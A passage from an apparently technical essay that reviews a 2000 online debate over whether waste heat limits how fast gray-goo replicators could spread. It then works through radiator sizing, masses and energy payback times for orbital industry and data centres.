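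Several people criticised the paper within days. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, called the 20-month scenario absurd because it assumes that the machines try to stay hidden until they have eaten everything. He argued that people would notice the loss of New York without checking the global temperature. He also argued that a design meant to escape detection would waste as little energy as possible, and at 10 MJ/kg the seven months shrink to about three weeks. He cited the paper's figure of 38 MJ/kg for plants as evidence that 100 MJ/kg is pessimistic, but 38 MJ is roughly the energy plants store with each kilogram of carbon, not the energy they waste.

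Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, replied that he knew of no evidence that copying could be both fast and energy-efficient. Living cells move most molecules by diffusion, which is slow but produces little heat, and nearly reversible machines would also have to work slowly. He added that prepared defenders could respond within days or weeks, but even 20 months would make little difference to unprepared ones. His physical argument is sound in general, but it doesn't establish how slow an efficient machine must be, and Drexler's factory is meant to use only 4 MJ/kg while copying itself in an hour.

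*Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem* (McCluskey, 2000) raises what seems the most damaging objection, that machines can kill a forest without converting all of it. If they turned a tenth of the living matter into copies and stored the rest for later, they could spread about ten times as fast for the same heat. They could also move heat from the advancing edge to places they had already stripped. McCluskey suggested calculating the limit from the least energy needed to disable living things, but nobody in the exchange did the calculation. Finney and McCluskey both doubted that detection was the hard part, and McCluskey gave AIDS and wildfires as examples of threats that people notice early and still fail to contain.

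Heat therefore rules out the two-hour version of the disaster for machines that release tens of megajoules of waste heat per kilogram, but it doesn't guarantee months of warning.

### Radiators in vacuum

A factory in space, like the Earth itself, can shed heat only by radiating it. A surface with an emissivity of 0.9, meaning that it radiates 90% as well as a perfect radiator, emits:

power per square metre = 0.9 × σ × T⁴

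At 300 kelvin, each square metre of radiating surface emits 413 watts, so radiating one kilowatt takes 2.4 square metres. At 600 kelvin, each square metre emits 16 times as much, and one kilowatt takes 0.15 square metres. A panel that radiates from both sides can be half the size. Sunlight and infrared radiation from the Earth warm the panel and increase the area required, especially for a cool panel.

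Plans for data centres in orbit give realistic radiator masses. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) sizes a radiator to shed 1.25 megawatts of heat at 350 kelvin. Each square metre sheds about 500 watts, after subtracting the heat absorbed from its surroundings, so the radiator covers 2,500 square metres and weighs 12.5 tonnes, or 10 kg per kilowatt. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) gives a preliminary design for a lighter radiator, made of thin aluminium tubes and graphite fins, which sheds about 2 kilowatts and weighs 5 kg, or 2.5 kg per kilowatt.

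Radiators lengthen the energy payback time because the industry has to build them as well as its collectors. The table is based on assumed energies of 85 MJ/kg to make a radiator, which is the figure given earlier for aluminium sheet, and 500 MJ/kg to launch it from Earth. The radiators in the second and third rows are hotter, and are assumed to have the same mass per square metre as the first design.

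| Radiator | Mass (kg per kW) | Added payback, made in space | Added payback, launched from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre design, 350 K | 10 | 10 days | 68 days |
| The same at 400 K | 5.2 | 5 days | 35 days |
| The same at 600 K | 0.9 | 1 day | 6 days |
| Tethered design | 2.5 | 2.5 days | 17 days |

In constant sunlight, a film as light as Binder's would recover the energy used to make and launch it in just under two days. With the heavier data-centre radiator, the energy payback time rises to about 70 days. Radiators could therefore limit the growth of a fast-growing industry in orbit far more than solar collectors would.

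Hotter radiators can be smaller, but electronics limit how hot they can run. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that going from 350 to 385 kelvin cuts the ideal area by a factor of 1.46, if the chips can tolerate the heat. Furnaces could easily use radiators at 600 kelvin. For electronics, a heat pump could raise the temperature of the waste heat from 350 to 600 kelvin. In theory this takes at least 0.7 kilowatts for each kilowatt of heat removed, and a real pump might need twice that. Even with the extra collectors and larger heat load, the payback time would fall from 70 days to about 20, not counting the pump itself. The pump would save energy overall if it weighed less than about 7 kg per kilowatt of cooling.

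A cooling failure leaves little time to react. In the megawatt data-centre design, a 25 kg computer module that produces 5 kilowatts of heat warms by 0.4 °C a second if its cooling stops, and uses up a safety margin of 25 °C in about a minute. A machine that copies itself in an hour would need 28 kilowatts per kilogram and, with the same heat capacity per kilogram, would use up that margin in half a second.

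An industry in space could also do without separate radiators by spreading its machines across its solar panels. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16-megawatt satellite made of thousands of panels, with solar cells and computers spread over sheets that also serve as radiators. Near the Earth, a flat panel that absorbs 90% of the sunlight and radiates from both sides settles at about 58 °C, even if all its electricity turns back into heat on the panel. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the same panel would reach about 260 °C, too hot for ordinary electronics.
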